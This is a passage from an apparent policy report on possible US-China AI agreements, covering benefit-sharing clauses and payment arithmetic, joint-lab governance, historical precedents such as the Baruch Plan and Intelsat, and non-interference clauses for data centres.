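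Suppose the United States would accept a lead of no less than six months and China would accept being no more than four months behind. No gap would satisfy both, even if it could be measured perfectly. If the American minimum were three months, any gap between three and four months would satisfy both, but testers would need to measure it far more precisely than they can now.

One reply is that the gap each government would accept isn't fixed. If both came to believe that a race might end with AI systems nobody could control, each would accept a larger gap than it would today. Fearon's bargaining model supports this, since states give in sooner when having no deal would be worse for them. Friedman answers that a shared danger doesn't determine which country keeps the lead. He also thinks Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to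 an arrangement that exposed their research and constrained their military.

ChinaTalk argues that limits on American companies' compute or research methods would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it, because China would slow down too. The United States might then be able to slow down without a treaty. But this would not reassure Beijing, which would remain behind with no promise that the gap would ever close.

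Some people argue that a modest lead is in America's interest, because a large lead would frighten China into working harder to catch up. Astral Codex Ten discusses this as an argument for selling chips to China and rejects it as too clever, since the United States would give up a real advantage now to influence a reaction it can only guess at.

Trading concessions on the gap for something else looks more promising. Friedman favours starting with small, reversible steps, including joint tests for specific catastrophic abilities and conditional relief from export controls. In the example where the United States insists on a lead of at least six months and China will accept at most four, China might tolerate seven if it could buy more chips for its hospitals and factories. Any gap between six and seven months would then suit both. But the extra chips could also help China train better models,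 so the United States would need a way to limit their use or have to accept that its lead might shrink.

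## Clauses that share the benefits of AI

Besides extra chips, a leader could offer its rival money, access to its finished models, or an explanation of how to build them in return for keeping its lead. Some of these offers would close the gap, while others would only make it easier for the rival to accept.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for GovAI, distinguishes between sharing the resources that go into AI, access to AI systems, and the financial proceeds. Between rivals, it helps to treat two of the resources, compute and knowledge, separately, because a government can cut off rented compute but can't take back a training method it has shared.

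| What the leader shares | Effect on its lead | Dependence on the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Compensates for the lead, and narrows it only if the follower can buy or build what it lacks | Low once paid, though budgets may come to rely on it |
| Use of finished models | Narrows the gap in deployment but not in quality | High if the leader runs the model, low if the follower has its own copy |
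| Compute | Narrows the lead directly | High if rented, lower if the follower holds the chips |
| Knowledge of how to build models | Narrows the gap in quality if the follower has enough chips | Low |

Money is the most flexible benefit to share, but China most lacks advanced chips, and American rules stop it from buying them. A payment would therefore do more to compensate China for being behind than to help it catch up, at least until its own chip factories improved.

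Access to models would help the Chinese economy sooner. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes benefits that spread through markets from those shared deliberately. Much of the market route between the United States and China is closed. Dennis and colleagues note that in January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic excluded China from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

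If the model runs on American computers, the United States can slow the service, withhold the newest version or switch it off. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) lists such restrictions and data theft among the dangers for states that rely on American or Chinese AI. A copy on Chinese computers would remove most of these dangers, but only if China had enough chips to run it. In discussing a plan for a joint laboratory, LawAI points out that a country with 10,000 times less compute than its rival can run 10,000 times fewer copies of the same model. The plan would therefore split the compute for running models roughly equally.

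### The Windfall Clause and offers to rivals

The best-known proposal binds companies rather than states. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest that AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large profits, and that they do so before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits. The rate rises in steps, like an income tax:

| Part of a company's profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part it donates |
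|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in a year when world output is $268 trillion. It owes $24 billion on the profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and $464 billion on the profit above 1%. The total of $488 billion is just under 10% of its profit.

The promise is cheap if the company makes it early. Assuming a 1% chance of such profits by 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. Their assumptions seem to imply a cost closer to $1 billion, but that is still small compared with the hundreds of billions a year the promise might one day pay out.

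*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China could agree now that whichever of them wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of everything, although the average share is the same. But on this reasoning, a state that became 95% sure of winning would offer only about 5%, so the state that is behind should want the agreement early.

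Few other proposals are meant for rivals. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, focus mainly on poorer countries that might otherwise miss out. Dennis and colleagues also write mostly about poorer countries, but they suggest that an extremely dominant United States might offer its competitors restricted, conditional sharing to reassure them that their basic interests were safe. They expect this to be riskier and politically harder than sharing with other countries.

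*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war unless development slows. The two governments agree on monitoring, mostly of the United States, and China might also receive the previous generation of models or a direct share of the gains from American growth.

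*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would let rival governments buy shares in the leading AI company, with each country limited to perhaps 20%. Plan A relies mainly on sharing knowledge. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, it would also require companies to provide access to their models.

### A payment clause with numbers

A treaty version of the Windfall Clause might read as follows:

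> If the AI profits of all companies under a party's jurisdiction exceed 1% of world output in a calendar year, that party shall pay 20% of the excess by the following 30 June. Half of the payment goes to the other party. The rest goes to a fund that divides it among all other countries by population.

If world output is $120 trillion, which is close to its present level, payments start once AI profits pass $1.2 trillion. What the leader then owes depends heavily on what counts as AI profit. The profits below are invented, but all four rows could describe the same economy in the same year:

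| Definition of AI profit | Profit | Total payment | Rival's half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits of companies that develop AI models | $1.0 trillion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Those plus the profits of chipmakers and cloud companies | $2.4 trillion | $240 billion | $120 billion |
| The same, after deducting the full cost of new data centres | $1.2 trillion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Extra profit that all companies make because of AI | $6.0 trillion | $960 billion | $480 billion |

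The broadest definition best fits the clause's purpose, but nobody can observe what a bank would have earned without AI. Deducting the cost of data centres all at once is especially harmful, because a leader that reinvested everything would owe nothing while its lead was growing fastest. The treaty could instead require companies to spread the cost over five years. In the example, companies would then report $2.16 trillion in the first year, and the leader would owe $192 billion.

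The clause adds up the profits of all of a party's companies because the original rates apply to each company separately. In the example from O'Keefe and colleagues, ten companies sharing the $5 trillion equally would have owed a total of $23 billion instead of $488 billion. Companies could also book their profits in a third country. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) mentions formulary allocation as one remedy, in which governments use a formula, often based on sales, staff and assets, to divide a multinational's profit among countries.

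The recipient formula matters as much as the rate. Under the draft clause, China would get $120 billion of a $240 billion American payment. It would get about $43 billion if the payment were divided among all countries except the United States by population, and about $55 billion if it were divided by economic output. Poorer countries would have good reason to object to a formula that reserved half the payment for the world's second-largest economy.

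### Whether payments can offset faster growth

Even $480 billion a year would not hold the two economies level for long. Suppose they start with outputs of 60 and 40, roughly the present proportion between American and Chinese output at market exchange rates. AI then lets the leader grow by 10% a year while the follower grows by 5%. If the leader produces L and the follower F, the payment that keeps their incomes at 3 to 2 is:

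P = (L − 1.5F) / 2.5

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Payment needed | Share of leader's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0 | 42.0 | 1.2 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 96.6 | 51.1 | 8.0 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 155.6 | 65.2 | 23.2 | 14.9% |

The United States produces about 26% of world output, or $31 trillion in the example. The $480 billion payment is about 1.5% of American output, which is nearly enough in the first year but far too little by the fifth. Payments would rise with profits, but the follower would receive only a tenth of the profits above the trigger. Even if AI profits reached half of American output, the follower would get less than 5% of that output.

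The calculation assumes that the follower consumes the money. The follower could instead invest it, which would help its economy grow. Suppose each unit of investment adds 0.2 units to yearly output, and the leader would otherwise have invested the money itself. A payment of 6 at the start, a tenth of the leader's output, would then make both economies grow by 8%. Relative to output, that payment is more than six times as large as the most generous one in the earlier table.

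A payment clause of this size therefore compensates the follower for falling behind. A follower that mainly wants to be richer might accept it. One that fears coercion by a much larger rival benefits only if it can spend the money on becoming less vulnerable.

### Nuclear technology and the deep seabed

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions two reasons for sharing benefits. One is fairness, since everyone bears some of the risk from AI. The other is that many international agreements are deals in which one side gives something up in return for a benefit. Two older treaties offered technology as part of such a deal.

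In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Article IV confirmed their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Nearly every country eventually joined, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has helped many of them use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation. It is hard to say how much Article IV contributed to the treaty's wide membership, because most states also had security reasons to join.

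Article IV specifies no quantity, price or deadline, so suppliers have largely decided for themselves what to share. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricting sales of technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, which can be used for both power stations and bombs. Many developing countries complained that these controls broke the promise in Article IV. Iran later argued that the article, which doesn't mention enrichment, entitled it to enrich uranium, while the UN Security Council demanded that it stop.

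The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 was far more specific. It declared the minerals of the deep seabed "the common heritage of mankind" and created an International Seabed Authority to manage them, with its own mining company, the Enterprise. Any other company that wanted to mine had to propose an area large enough for two operations, and the Authority would reserve half for the Enterprise or developing countries. If the Enterprise couldn't buy suitable technology on the open market, the other company had to supply its own technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms.

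The United States refused to sign, largely because of the seabed rules, and other industrial countries also stayed out. In 1994 governments negotiated a new agreement that dropped the requirement to transfer technology. The Enterprise would have to buy technology on the open market or obtain it through joint ventures, and the Authority could only ask companies and their governments to help. Most industrial countries then joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it.

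The reserved areas survived, but by the end of 2025 the Authority had not licensed any commercial mining, so there were no mining profits to share. The United States, whose technology mattered most, stayed outside the treaty even after it got the duty to transfer technology removed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters.

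### What could make a leader keep paying

The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 exceeded this target in 2023. An AI leader would be even freer to break a promise to share AI's benefits, and much more tempted to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that once a state had superintelligence, it would no longer have an incentive to share power.

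OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised everything above the cap to its non-profit parent, an arrangement similar in spirit to the Windfall Clause. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit received a stake of about 26% instead.

A broken promise of payments can also leave the follower worse off than no promise would, because the follower may have cut its own AI programme or planned its budget around the money. It therefore needs something it can keep if the payments stop.

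The leader could deposit money with a neutral bank in advance and forfeit it if it stopped paying. Leaving aside the damage to its reputation, the leader would still save money by stopping unless the deposit was worth as much as the remaining payments. At a discount rate of 10%, a promise of $120 billion a year forever is worth $1.2 trillion, or $2.4 trillion if payments grew by 5% a year. Few legislatures would approve a deposit that large. It would be more practical for the follower to make its concessions in stages, each after an instalment arrived, so that it never had much at risk.

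Ownership stakes avoid some of these problems. A shareholder benefits when a company reinvests its profits, because the shares become more valuable, so the leader can't avoid sharing by building more data centres. In the example with $5 trillion in profit, a 20% stake would pay its owner $1 trillion a year, about twice what the Windfall Clause would raise, if the company paid out all its profit. The rival would have to buy the shares, but it could do so before anyone knew how much they would be worth.

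Bostrom argues that property rights may be more reliable than an institution invented for AI, because powerful people in many countries already depend on them. Under his model, the United States would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Shares with extra votes could be restricted to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI.

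But states do override property rights in a serious conflict. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. In the 1970s Iran acquired an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company in France, and lent a billion dollars towards its plant. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government withdrew from the arrangement but later asked for its share of the uranium. France refused to deliver it, and the two countries did not settle their dispute over the money until 1991. The United States could likewise freeze or seize a Chinese stake in an American AI company, and the follower would lose its shares just when it needed them.

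Assets on the follower's territory are harder to take away. Bostrom suggests spreading an AI company's data centres across several countries, whose governments could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its word. If a tenth of the leader's existing chips and a tenth of its new chips each year were placed in China, the follower's security would grow along with the leader's economy. The United States would worry that China might seize the chips without any breach, or steal the models running on them. It could reduce the risk of theft by keeping its newest models off those chips, but the chips themselves would still be useful to China.

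None of these arrangements would hold back a state with a decisive strategic advantage, which could ignore the loss or take the assets back by force. They are more useful in the years before any state gains that advantage, when the leading state would still be hurt by losing a tenth of its chips or a large deposit.

### Know-how that is dangerous to share

Sharing knowledge is less vulnerable to broken promises, because the leader can't take back what it has already taught. This irreversibility is also the main objection to sharing knowledge. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access to advanced AI could help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that the harm could outweigh the benefits of sharing. India's nuclear test shows that peaceful technology can end up in a weapons programme.

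The objection is weaker when the recipient is the Chinese government. Chinese developers are six to eight months behind on most estimates, so they would probably acquire much of the ability soon anyway. The objection is stronger against publication, which would also give the knowledge to people who could not have developed it themselves. Even a confidential transfer gives spies and criminals another place to steal the knowledge from.

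Sharing could also encourage racing. Dennis and colleagues cite work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which technology transfers narrow the gap enough that a lagging state joins a race it would otherwise have avoided. China is already racing, so this risk mainly applies to sharing with third countries. Sharing money or guaranteed access to AI may instead discourage racing, because it makes losing less damaging.

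A leader could reduce the danger by sharing results, such as a new medicine or a fix for a flaw in widely used software, instead of methods. Rivals already share some safety information. For example, the United States gives China data from its space surveillance to prevent satellite collisions. The leader could also let the follower use models that run on the leader's computers, and block dangerous requests. But the leader could then see how the follower used them, and no government would want to send its military or industrial secrets through a rival's computers.

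Older models are a possible compromise, but if new generations arrive every six months or so, the previous American generation may be no better than China's own best. A clause could still use them as insurance:

> A party shall give the other a complete copy of each new AI model twelve months after that party's companies or agencies first use it, unless a joint panel finds that the model could help someone cause mass casualties.

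This would require the United States to give up little now. If the US lead grew to two years, China would start receiving models about a year ahead of its own and have the right to run them on its own chips. The exception for dangerous models would become the hardest part to apply, because the most capable models are the most likely to fall under it.

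## Developing AI jointly with a rival

A leader in AI could technically hand over a new model immediately instead of waiting a year. A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost. Goldstein and Salib (2025) start from this fact in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. If the United States gave China every new model on the day it was ready, China would catch up at once and the United States would still have the model.

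They prefer joint development to disarmament because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up new medicines, faster science and a good deal of wealth, whereas a country that scraps missiles can spend the money on housing or schools. They consider racing worse still, because it could provoke a preventive war. If both countries had the same models, neither would gain a decisive military advantage from having the best AI.

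### Why a promise to share isn't enough

Suppose the leader's best model is seven months ahead of the follower's. The leader promises to share everything, but it keeps that model secret and hands over one that is four months older. The shared model is still three months ahead of the follower's best, and the follower can't tell from it that a better one exists. The follower could be sure of cheating only if the shared model were worse than its own. By that test, the leader could hold back almost its entire lead without getting caught.

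Ronald Reagan faced this problem when he offered to share the results of American missile defence research with the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders feared the research because, as the Nuclear Museum explains, a working defence would have let the United States strike first with nuclear weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot*, Mikhail Gorbachev said at the 1986 Reykjavik summit that he didn't believe the offer, adding, "You don't even share oil and gas technology with us." A Chinese negotiator could make the same objection today, since the United States restricts chip exports to China.

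Goldstein and Salib propose a joint lab that would be the best in the world. Chinese researchers would help train each new model, so China wouldn't have to rely on American statements about what it could do. Goldstein and Salib imagine merging two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a lab that would pay the highest salaries and receive both governments' investments in AI.

China would still need to know that no American company had more capable AI than the joint lab. Whether one did would depend largely on how much compute stayed outside the lab. The United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute in 2025 and China about 15%, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). Suppose, then, that the United States has 5 units of compute and China has 1, and that China contributes its whole unit to the lab. If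 the United States contributes 2 units, the lab has 3 and another 3 remain outside it. For the lab to have three times as much compute as remains outside, the United States would have to contribute 3.5 units, or 70% of its total. Merging OpenAI with DeepSeek would probably fall well short of this, because Google, Anthropic and the other American developers would keep their own chips.

### Choices for the drafter

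The most detailed design is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. The project would belong to the United States and eight allies. China could join later but wouldn't be a founder, on the assumption that the United States would refuse to accept it as one. A project between rivals would have to settle the same points differently.

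The drafter must first decide whether the lab will be the only place where the parties develop frontier AI. Under Forethought's proposal, members may not train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP elsewhere unless the project approves the run and checks that the model won't be able to automate much AI research. A lab that competes with private companies would be far easier to set up, but it would limit the leader's advantage only while it stayed ahead of those companies. The leader could also send it second-rate researchers and old chips.

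Where the project is located affects what each party has if it collapses. Suppose the leader has contributed 4 of its 5 units and the follower its only unit, and each would seize whatever is on its own territory.

| Where the lab's 5 units are | Leader's compute after a collapse | Follower's compute after a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to contributions | 5 | 1 |
| Half in each country | 3.5 | 2.5 |
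| Anywhere, if a kill switch disables all of it | 1 | 0 |

Dividing the lab equally gives the follower a reason to break up the project, while dividing it proportionally leaves the follower as weak as before. Forethought would give kill switches to the leaders of every founding country. These make seizure pointless, but the follower should then keep some chips at home. Dividing the lab would also reduce performance somewhat. Abecassis and colleagues think developers can link data centres across borders, but expect those who keep their chips together to retain a small advantage.

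Goldstein and Salib want the staff to mix freely, because the ideas that spread informally between them would help both countries. Mixed teams would also make it harder to hide a method. If only Americans prepared the training data, their Chinese colleagues might never learn what the Americans had left out. The project would need an exemption from American export law, which can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export to that person's country.

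Forethought suggests encrypting the model weights and giving each founding member a part, so that nobody can use them unless two thirds of the founders agree. With two parties, both would have to agree. This is a sensible way to guard an untested model, but once hospitals and banks depend on the model, either government could shut down the other's services in a quarrel. Each party should therefore get a complete copy when the lab approves a model for use.

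Forethought's proposal would give the United States 52% of the votes and the other founders a combined 15%. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need a two-thirds majority. Other members could buy another 23%, but even if China bought all of it, the United States and the other founders would have 67% and could outvote it, so China would be unlikely to accept the arrangement. Equal votes would be fairer but could produce deadlock, so the treaty has to specify what happens when the parties disagree. If a training run needs both parties' votes, either can block it for safety reasons or because it would benefit from a delay.

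Goldstein and Salib propose one base model that each country adapts to its own politics and values. But developers now get much of a model's ability from training that comes after the base model, so a country could turn its national version into a much better system. The treaty would need to limit further training, as MIRI's draft does.

Goldstein and Salib don't explain what would happen to private labs outside the merger. Forethought proposes hiring one or more private labs to do the work and funding training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than those labs could otherwise manage. The other labs could still build products on the shared models, but their investors would probably demand compensation.

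A clause for two rivals might combine these choices, again with placeholder figures:

> Neither party shall permit a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the joint laboratory. Each party shall appoint half of every research team. The laboratory shall begin a run only if both parties consent, and shall give each party a complete copy of every model it approves for use. Neither party shall use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a copy further. If a party withdraws, both shall receive all the laboratory's models and methods, and the limit on outside runs shall continue for twelve months.

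The last sentence keeps either side from leaving with something the other lacks. The twelve months give the other party time to rebuild its own programme, though a party willing to leave may also be willing to ignore the limit.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States once proposed something similar for nuclear technology. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, and David Lilienthal concluded that inspections alone couldn't stop countries from building bombs. Its *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), published by the State Department, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, run its own reactors and do all the dangerous work itself.

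Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN's atomic energy commission, presented a modified version that June. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), gives two reasons for a joint monopoly that also apply to AI. If only the Authority could lawfully do dangerous work, anyone else seen doing it would be sending "an unambiguous danger signal". And the Authority had to know more about atomic energy than anyone else to recognise misuse. Baruch also wanted to spread the Authority's plants around the world, and he warned that a country that seized one might build a bomb within 12 months.

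The United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on who should give something up first. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until the controls worked. The United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then withdrawn, losing little. The Soviet counterproposal instead required all atomic weapons to be destroyed within three months and left each country to punish its own violators.

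A better timetable might not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspections could have satisfied the Americans without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. Many American officials wanted to keep their monopoly and expected it to last for years. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet proposal, later wrote that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for its report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949.

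A joint AI lab would face the same dispute about timing. If the United States explained its training methods before China opened its data centres, China could take the methods and withdraw. If China opened its data centres first, it would reveal what was in them and might get nothing in return. The parties could reduce the risk by making many small exchanges, so that neither would gain much by withdrawing after any one of them.

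Zaidi and Dafoe also note that private companies are developing most AI, while governments controlled early nuclear technology. They see no point at which better AI stops being useful, whereas more bombs add little to a country's security once it can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack. Both differences would make the leader more reluctant to give up its position.

### CERN, Intelsat and the bridge powers

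Proposals for joint AI projects often cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its members pay roughly in proportion to national income, and it publishes its results. Scientists from rival countries, including the United States and China, have worked there for decades, as did many Russians until CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024. Such cooperation is much easier in particle physics than in AI, because discovering a new particle doesn't make any country richer or better armed. A CERN for AI could study safety or publish research, but it would limit a country's lead only if the most valuable work took place there.

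ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, is closer to a joint AI lab. Its members are the United States, China, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. They build most of its parts at home and share the resulting knowledge. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected to switch the reactor on in about ten years, but the current target is 2034. An AI lab that moved at a similar pace would soon fall behind private companies, and then it would no longer reassure either country.

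Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, was much quicker. The United States and its allies founded it in 1964, launched a satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) attributes this speed to a compromise between the United States and the other members. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and an American company ran the system. In return, the other members got free access to all the technical information, and the most important decisions usually needed some European support. The founders also agreed to renegotiate, and from 1973 no member could have more than 40% of the votes, however much it used the system.

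A rival would struggle to accept the same bargain for AI. American allies could tolerate nine years of American dominance because the satellites didn't threaten them. Forethought's AI treaty might not settle the permanent arrangements until five years after AGI, when a dominant partner might have no need to negotiate. And Intelsat wasn't a project between rivals. The United States wanted it partly as a victory over the Soviet Union, which stayed outside and launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Armed forces also kept separate satellites.

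Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership that leaves out both leaders. Their proposal, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is for "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and resources but too little compute to keep up alone. The work would take place at a few main sites. Members would contribute money, chips, data or researchers, and their rights to use the models could depend on how much they gave.

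Countries other than the United States and China have the talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in one of them. Compute is scarcer. In the data that Abecassis and colleagues use, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. Five planned European sites would add at least 500,000 advanced chips by 2027, although the American total is also growing quickly.

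The partnership would protect its members from depending on either leader, but it would not narrow the gap between the leaders. It could still help a US-China agreement by training experts from other countries who understood frontier AI well enough to host part of a joint lab or settle its disputes.

### What stays unequal when both use the same model

Two countries with the same model may gain very different amounts from it. In Sytsma's equation for the income gap between two blocs, if capital's share of output is 40% and the leader has twice the follower's capital per person, technology quality and deployment, the leader produces about three times as much per person. Sharing the model removes the gap in quality, but the leader still produces twice as much per person.

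The sharing may do more good over time. In the earlier illustration, the gaps in quality and deployment each widened the other, so both grew by 5% a year despite diffusion. If sharing keeps the quality gap at zero, the deployment gap shrinks by 10% a year. After ten years, about 35% of it remains, whereas without sharing it would have grown by 63%. The illustration leaves out reinvested profits, which could still let the richer country pull ahead.

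Goldstein and Salib see part of this problem, so they want the two countries to split the compute for running models roughly equally. Based on each country's share in 2025, the United States would have to give China 40% of its compute or add none until China's had grown fivefold. The split would also need renewing, because it wouldn't last if only one country could buy the next generation of chips.

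Much of the proposal's effect on relative advantage comes from the equal split, which is a limit on compute. If both countries had equal compute and published their research, as Plan A suggests, their models would probably be similar even without a joint lab. The lab would still make it harder to withhold a method, and it would let the two governments decide together when to slow down.

China would hold some of the remaining advantages. It installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots and could use a shared model in factories that the United States doesn't have. American firms might be quicker to use it in software and finance. Washington could reasonably complain that the lab would require the United States to share what it does best without requiring the same of China.

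### Spies, failures and secret projects

Many American officials would dismiss the lab as an invitation to espionage. Even a safety exchange worries them, as the title of RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security Without Diffusing Technology?* (2025) shows. Inside the lab, though, the two parties are meant to learn each other's methods. They would still have to protect chip designs and military systems outside it from each other, and keep the lab's own work from everyone else. Forethought accepts that security is harder with more participants. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suspects that the difficulty of containing the technology could rule out a multilateral project altogether. If the project broke up, Chinese researchers would keep what they had learned, so the United States could never fully reverse its decision to join.

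If a single lab's model had a hidden flaw, both countries would have it, and neither would have an independent system to fall back on. Goldstein and Salib still expect a joint lab to be safer overall than competing labs, because developers in a race have a reason to cut corners. That is plausible if the lab uses the time it gains for safety work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that one team estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage of development while a separate team manages the risks. The parties could also keep an older model, built by different people, for emergencies.

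The same report advises preparing for a power grab from inside the project. Whoever controlled the only frontier lab might gain power far beyond AI research, and two governments that ran it together could dictate terms to everyone else. Forethought proposes splitting the model weights, giving several governments kill switches and forbidding the lab to build AI that is loyal to one country or person. These measures protect members from one another better than they protect outsiders, so countries outside a US-China lab would have good reason to want seats on its board or a partnership of their own.

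The hardest objection to answer is that either country might run a secret project alongside the joint one, as Stalin would probably have done. Its researchers could bring home everything they learned at the joint lab. The secret project would still need compute, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that with a tenth of the lab's compute, it would be one to two years behind. That lead protects the other country only if inspectors can find large hidden data centres and the secret project doesn't discover a much better method. A country could also keep its most talented researchers at home, and inspectors couldn't prove it.

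Current policy is far from joint development. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy 2026) describes a de facto licensing regime for American models as part of an effort to secure technological dominance. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander 2026) supports talks with China, but not about access to American models. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, critics of the talks expect Beijing to use them mainly to complain about export controls.

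A joint project could begin with something less valuable than a frontier model, such as verification equipment. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The measurements helped the two governments agree on how to check a limit on underground tests, and neither side had to teach the other how to build a better bomb. American and Chinese engineers could similarly work together to build and test equipment for counting chips or detecting large training runs. This work wouldn't narrow the lead, but both governments would need such equipment before they could trust a joint lab or a limit on compute.

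## Promises not to interfere with a rival's infrastructure or politics

A non-interference commitment forbids acts such as tampering with the cooling of a rival's data centre or running a secret campaign among its voters, but it doesn't limit how far ahead a leader may get. A leader in AI would probably be better than the follower at both kinds of interference.

A non-interference agreement needs separate clauses for infrastructure and politics. A data centre has a specific location, owner and power supply, and engineers can usually work out whether someone has damaged it. A country's politics has much less clear boundaries, and most foreign influence on it comes through legal trade, journalism and diplomacy.

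### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

The UN Group of Governmental Experts (2015), whose 20 members included the United States and China, recommended norms for how states should behave online. Under one of them, reproduced in ICT4Peace's *Critical Infrastructure and Offensive Cyber Operations* (2019), a state should not conduct or knowingly support computer activity contrary to its obligations under international law that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its use. Later UN groups reaffirmed the norms, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, but they remain voluntary.

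As a treaty term, this norm would fail some of the five tests for a recognisable breach. Each state decides for itself which infrastructure is critical. A UN text held by the Cyber Policy Portal gives examples, including hospitals, banks, energy and water, but a state need not disclose its choice. The norm's reference to international law also gives an accused government the easy defence of denying that it had any such obligation.

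The norm covers damage but not preparation for damage. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport companies, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies believed the hackers wanted to be able to cause disruption in a future crisis. China denied involvement. If the American account is right, the hackers had gained the means to do great harm without yet breaking the norm.

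### Lists of nuclear sites

India and Pakistan made a more exact promise in the *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), which is about a page long. Each country must refrain from "undertaking, encouraging or participating in" any action aimed at destroying or damaging a nuclear installation in the other. The agreement lists what is protected, including reactors, fuel factories, enrichment plants and large stores of radioactive material. Every 1 January, the two countries must tell each other the latitude and longitude of their sites.

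India and Pakistan's promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities goes further than the laws of war. NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* compares it with two protocols to the Geneva Conventions, which protect nuclear power stations if an attack could cause severe civilian losses. The promise also covers enrichment plants, even those that make material for bombs.

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of facilities every January for more than three decades, even when they had no official contact, according to the Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024). The report describes the lists as covering "at least a set" of each country's facilities, so they may be incomplete. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, from CISSM at the University of Maryland, finds that both countries have complied with the agreement in peace and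 in conflict.

It is hard to tell how much of this restraint comes from the agreement. Bombing a reactor could contaminate land on both sides of the border, and the victim could retaliate in kind. Destroying a data centre releases no radiation, so restraint would depend more on the promise itself.

### A clause for data centres and their power

An equivalent for AI might read:

> Neither party shall destroy, damage or interrupt a listed site, alter the software or data there, install anything in its power, cooling or control systems, or help others do any of these things. A listed site is a data centre of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, together with the power stations and substations named beside it on the list. Each party shall give the other its list, with coordinates, every 1 January and within 30 days of any change. A site is protected only while it is on the list and open to the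 inspections in Annex B.

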